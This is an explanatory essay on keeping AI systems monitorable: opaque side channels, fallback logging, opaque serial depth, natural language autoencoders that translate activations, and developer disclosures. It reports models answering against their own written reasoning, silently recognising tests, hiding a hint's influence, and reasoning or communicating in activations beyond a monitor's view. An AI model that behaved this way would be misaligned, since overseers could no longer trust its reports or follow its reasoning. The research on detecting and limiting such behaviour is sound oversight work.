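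Rewarding wrong answers can also teach a model to give answers that contradict its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites a case from the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model repeatedly calculated 24, noticed that it kept writing 48, and still answered 48, which training rewarded. Anthropic often saw this behaviour when the training label was wrong. Using correct labels is therefore an easy way to help keep a model's answers consistent with its written reasoning.

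### Costs and remaining bypasses

| Method | Cost | Evidence | Bypass it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise disagreement with and without the channel | accuracy, where concepts are incomplete or the readable rule is too simple; many trial runs | strong reduction in channel use on two image datasets | information hidden in concept scores |
| Drop the channel at random | some accuracy at high rates | smaller reduction in channel use on face photographs | full use of the channel whenever it is on |
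| Separate the channel from the concepts | can ruin models whose channel selects rules | good arguments that it does not ensure readable predictions | decisions based on information unrelated to the concepts |
| Minimise the neural part | requires a reasonable equation to start from | much better parameters in simulations | an equation that absorbs part of a missing term |
| Fit the legible part first | can fix wrong parameters in place | worked for ship and quadcopter models; little effect on face photographs | an unlimited correction that overrules the legible part |
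| Price opaque actions | success rate, by up to the price on each kind of task | simple arithmetic; related rewards for skipping written reasoning | relabelled or bundled actions |
| Reward chains that predict the output | longer chains in some models; extra scoring | large gains in two deceptive models, partial recovery in a shortened one | reasoning in activations, followed by a written statement of the answer |
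| Protect the chain from pressure on outputs | little or none in the settings where it helped | better monitorability in two of three settings | omissions that other training rewards |

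## Limits on the opaque path and checks in use

People who deploy a model often cannot control how its developer trained it. They can still decide whether the opaque path stays open, how much can pass through it and what record it leaves. They can also try to translate what it carries.

### Removing the path

The performance lost by removing an opaque path depends on how much of the task the legible path can't handle. The table gives this loss for five comparisons from earlier sections.

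| Task | What the researchers left out | Score lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, 22 concepts | unlabelled values | 19 |
| Animals, 9 concepts | unlabelled values | about 24 |
| Questions about passages | the module that picks an answer straight from the text | 3 |
| Simulated software firm, Opus 4.8 | the shell | 22 |
| Banking, consulting and law, Opus 4.8 | the shell | 6 |

Removing the opaque path from a finished model can reduce accuracy far more than training the model without one. Zabounidis and colleagues' bird classifier lost 4 points of accuracy when trained without a side channel, but 75 when they filled the finished model's channel with random values. Random values are a harsh test, but a user who removes a channel from a finished model will probably have to retrain it.

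A system without an opaque fallback can also refer cases it can't settle to a person. Suppose a set of rules settles 700 of 1,000 loan applications and gets 95% of them right, while a black box gets 80% of the other 300 right. Together they make 905 correct decisions. If loan officers handle the 300 instead and get 90% right, the total rises to 935, but at ten minutes each the work takes 50 hours. The officers also have to write down their reasons, or their decisions will be unexplained too. If an officer pastes the application into a chatbot, the decision again depends on an opaque model.

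A side channel has no router to select which cases to refer to staff. The operator can instead run the model with and without the channel and refer the cases where the answers differ. For a model with a Sidechannel Independence Score of 60%, that would be 40% of cases, which may be more than the staff can handle.

### Narrowing it

A narrower side channel carries less information, but the limit has to be very tight to matter. Eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code, so a channel cut from 500 values to 20 can still hold the whole answer. Three yes-or-no values can distinguish only eight groups. If the species are equally common, a model using only those three values could be right at most 4% of the time, but on a yes-or-no question even one value can hold the answer.

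Width can still affect what a model learns. Marcou and colleagues' narrower model stayed more responsive to corrections, although its 20 values were more than enough to encode the species.

A cap on the number of calls limits how many log entries a reviewer has to read, but not what each call does. An agent that may run only three scripts can write three long ones. A cap on the share of cases is used up by whichever difficult cases arrive first, as when a lender lets the black box decide at most 10% of each day's applications and sends any further difficult ones to staff.

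Designers can also make typed actions the default and reserve free-form ones for named cases. The online shop from the earlier example might allow a script only when an order record is damaged or a customer has two accounts to merge. The scaffold should check that the case qualifies, because an agent could call any record damaged. These rules limit when a script can run, but once it is running, only its account's permissions limit what it can change. If the account can read orders but can't issue payments, the script can't make the most expensive mistakes.

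A cap on opaque serial depth limits unwritten serial work only if it covers the whole system, including its memory. Redwood Research points out that if a model stores opaque memories and reads them back later, the longest chain of such memories determines the depth. For example, if the 60-layer model with a depth of 5,160 updates an opaque memory once in each of 100 sessions, using one pass through its layers each time, the whole system has a depth of about 516,000. Memories and messages in ordinary text would not add to this depth.

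The cap does not limit anything the depth measure misses, such as parallel computation. Redwood Research also warns that a shallow model trained on the outputs of a much deeper one could inherit some of the deeper model's dangers.

### Recording each use

A useful log entry for a fallback records the case, the model version, the fallback's input and output, and why the system used it. The reason might be that no rule matched, the solver rejected the translation or no typed action existed. The recorded reason is more reliable if it comes from the routing software, because a model's explanation of why it needed a script is itself model output that needs checking.

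In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight of AI could fail. Taylor's summary lists incident response and logging among the neglected areas. The report recommends that developers keep logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour.

Operators should track the opaque share separately for each kind of task and each model version, because an overall figure can hide a large shift. Suppose a company runs two versions of a system on the same 1,000 easy cases and 100 hard ones.

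| Cases | Number | Old version: used the fallback | New version: used the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 90 (9%) | 50 (5%) |
| Hard | 100 | 20 (20%) | 60 (60%) |
| All | 1,100 | 110 (10%) | 110 (10%) |

Both versions send 10% of all cases to the fallback, but the new version sends most of the hard cases there, where nobody can follow how it handles them. With 100 hard cases, the difference between the two versions' shares is 40 percentage points and its standard error is about 6, so chance can't plausibly explain the change. The company has to decide which cases are hard before it runs either version, for example by how long they take a skilled person. If it defined hard cases as those that the router sends to the fallback, the share would always be 100%.

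The log shows how often the system used the fallback but not how often the fallback changed the answer. The company can estimate that by rerunning a sample with the fallback disabled. Suppose it reruns the new version's 60 hard fallback cases on the legible path, and 45 get the same answer as before. The fallback then made a difference in at most 15 cases. Systems that generate text with some randomness also vary from run to run, so the company should repeat the 60 cases with nothing changed. If 3 of them come out differently, the fallback probably accounts for about 12 of the 15. An agent's reruns need to use a copy of the systems it acts on, so that they don't repeat real actions such as the refund for the broken mug.

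This check doesn't work for a language model's unwritten reasoning, because the model can't produce an answer without its activations. Researchers have to disable the legible path instead by removing or altering the chain of thought, a method that has the weaknesses described earlier.

### Turning repeated fallbacks into rules and tools

If the same reason keeps appearing in the log, the legible path may be missing a part that someone could build. Suppose the shop's agent runs 400 scripts a month, and 240 of them refund some of the items in an order. A programmer could add a typed action, refund_items(order, items). If the new action handles 220 of those 240 refunds, the agent will run 180 scripts a month.

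Before releasing the action, the programmer can run it on the logged cases and compare its results with what the scripts did. People need to check a sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements, because an action that perfectly matches the scripts will also repeat their mistakes. The new action must also be narrow. An action called refund_logic with one free-text slot would reduce the number of scripts without making anything easier to read. The remaining scripts will tend to be unusual, so each may take longer to review.

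Rules can sometimes take over much of the work of an opaque component, as they did in Ferry and colleagues' hybrids and when Debot and Marra gave the Concept Memory Reasoner rules from a decision tree. Both groups derived the rules from training data. A team working from a log of fallbacks would have fewer examples, all of them cases its existing rules had failed to cover.

### Translating activations into text

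An operator who can't close the opaque path might still want to read what passes through it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a language model's activations into English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of that model. The verbalizer receives the activation from one layer at one token, inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a few short descriptive passages. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to reproduce the original activation.

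The two copies first learn from another model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then train together. The verbalizer gets more reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original, and a penalty discourages it from straying far from its initial writing style. The reconstruction score itself doesn't require readable text. In some early runs without the summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the score kept improving.

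The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

The reconstruction score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training on three Claude models. At a score of 0.7, the reconstruction still has 30% of the error of a constant guess.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested in several ways whether the NLA text reflects what the model is doing. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and at the end of the first line the NLA text mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written it. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and switched to the new rhyme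 about half the time, so the text had reflected something that influenced the output.

They also checked for hidden codes. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, which suggests that the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The third test concerned whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA text indicated this recognition in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that an activation that only registered artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. The experiment therefore shows that the text varies with some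 difference between tests and real use, but it is still unclear whether that difference amounts to a belief about being tested.

The text also contains many false statements. For example, an NLA given a passage about Korean historical records named a source that was not in the passage. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

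A chain of thought can be misleading too, but the model reads it before answering, so changing it can change the answer. A separate model writes the NLA text afterwards, and the answer doesn't depend on it. A good reconstruction score can't make up for this. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "honest" wherever it now writes "deceptive", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swapped the words back. The score would be the same, but the text would mislead readers. Denamganaï (2026) proves a general version of this point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*.

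Denamganaï also measured how much the NLA text helps a reader. Monitors had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of fluent alternatives with one or two claims altered. On a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect, a language model reading the NLA text scored 12% for one open model and about 25% for another. Given the conversation itself, it scored 92% to 100%. In another test, a misleading hint sometimes caused the model's answer. A simple probe could detect this in the activations, but the NLA text never mentioned the hint. Both models were fairly small, and NLAs for larger ones may do better.

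*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Qwen3-8B, a small model, judged a writer's age or native language better from NLA text about its own activations than from the writing itself, so the NLA had brought out information the model couldn't otherwise report. A short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the text more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made it vague.

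In one of their tests of unwritten reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered mathematics problems with only a number, and a judge checked whether the NLA text named a plausible method. Scores rose early in NLA training and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. Describing the method probably helps reconstruct the activation less than describing the problem does.

For these reasons, when Redwood Research calculates opaque serial depth, it does not count text as a readable step if a developer has strongly optimised that text to encode activations. Otherwise a developer could take a model that reasons in activations, pass each activation through an NLA before feeding it back into the model, and report a low depth.

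NLAs are still useful for finding things to investigate. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA text indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Using this clue, Anthropic found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the response. The researchers could confirm the explanation because they had the training data.

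The compute required limits how much anyone can read this way. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training an NLA for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### What developers disclose

Most of these checks require access that only the developer has, so several groups have asked developers to publish more. Korbak and colleagues asked in 2025 for regular reports on monitorability. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues want developers to state which properties their safety claims rely on, including what a model can do in a single pass, and to forecast whether those properties will last. If developers don't do this, a safety argument could stop being valid without anyone noticing.

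Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) proposes that each company report the approximate range of opaque serial depths across its general-purpose models. The range would cover all such models, including research prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies could also report whether a new method raises no-CoT capability more than it raises overall capability. About every six months, outside experts would review the evidence on monitorability and run their own experiments. Each company would also publish a policy on how it trades monitorability against performance.

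Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They gave all three the same marks:

| What developers could report | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|
| Outside access to raw chains of thought, and basic facts about the architecture | partial |
| How readable the chains are | partial |
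| Whether the chains reflect the model's actual reasoning | partial |
| How much harmful behaviour the monitor misses | partial |
| How much the chain helps a monitor that already sees the model's actions | full |

Even companies with full marks aren't comparable, because they use different tasks and measures. The third item is the most relevant for detecting drift. Davies and Bearman want developers to test it before and after post-training for every major release, which would give outsiders two measurements per release instead of one.

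The first objection to these measures is that keeping a model monitorable may mean giving up a faster or more capable design, though publishing a few more test results would take little effort. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised developers in January 2026 to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial tasks, "all else equal". That condition may rarely hold in a competitive market. According to IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the size of this "monitorability tax" determines whether voluntary agreements would be enough or governments would have to step in.

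Trade secrecy is a more serious obstacle to outside checking. Competitors can train their own models on raw chains of thought, and the chains sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share architectural details with outside evaluators when the details are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it considers the risk of accidental leaks high. Redwood Research concedes that its proposal would expose some intellectual property. It suggests that evaluators could verify a reported depth without seeing the design by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false claims. Developers can also share raw chains under agreed terms, as several did with METR for a pilot risk assessment.

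The remaining objection is that opaque serial depth and no-CoT capability are poor proxies because neither measures how much reasoning a model leaves unwritten. Redwood Research adds that agents could communicate a great deal without text by sharing parts of their stored activations, which would increase opaque serial depth only slightly.

A company can also tune its models to whatever test it has to report. Davies and Bearman therefore let developers choose their own tests, but then the results still can't be compared, which is a problem they criticise. A small common test alongside each company's own would probably be a better compromise.

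Disclosing a problem doesn't oblige a developer to act on it. OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessors and released it anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability.
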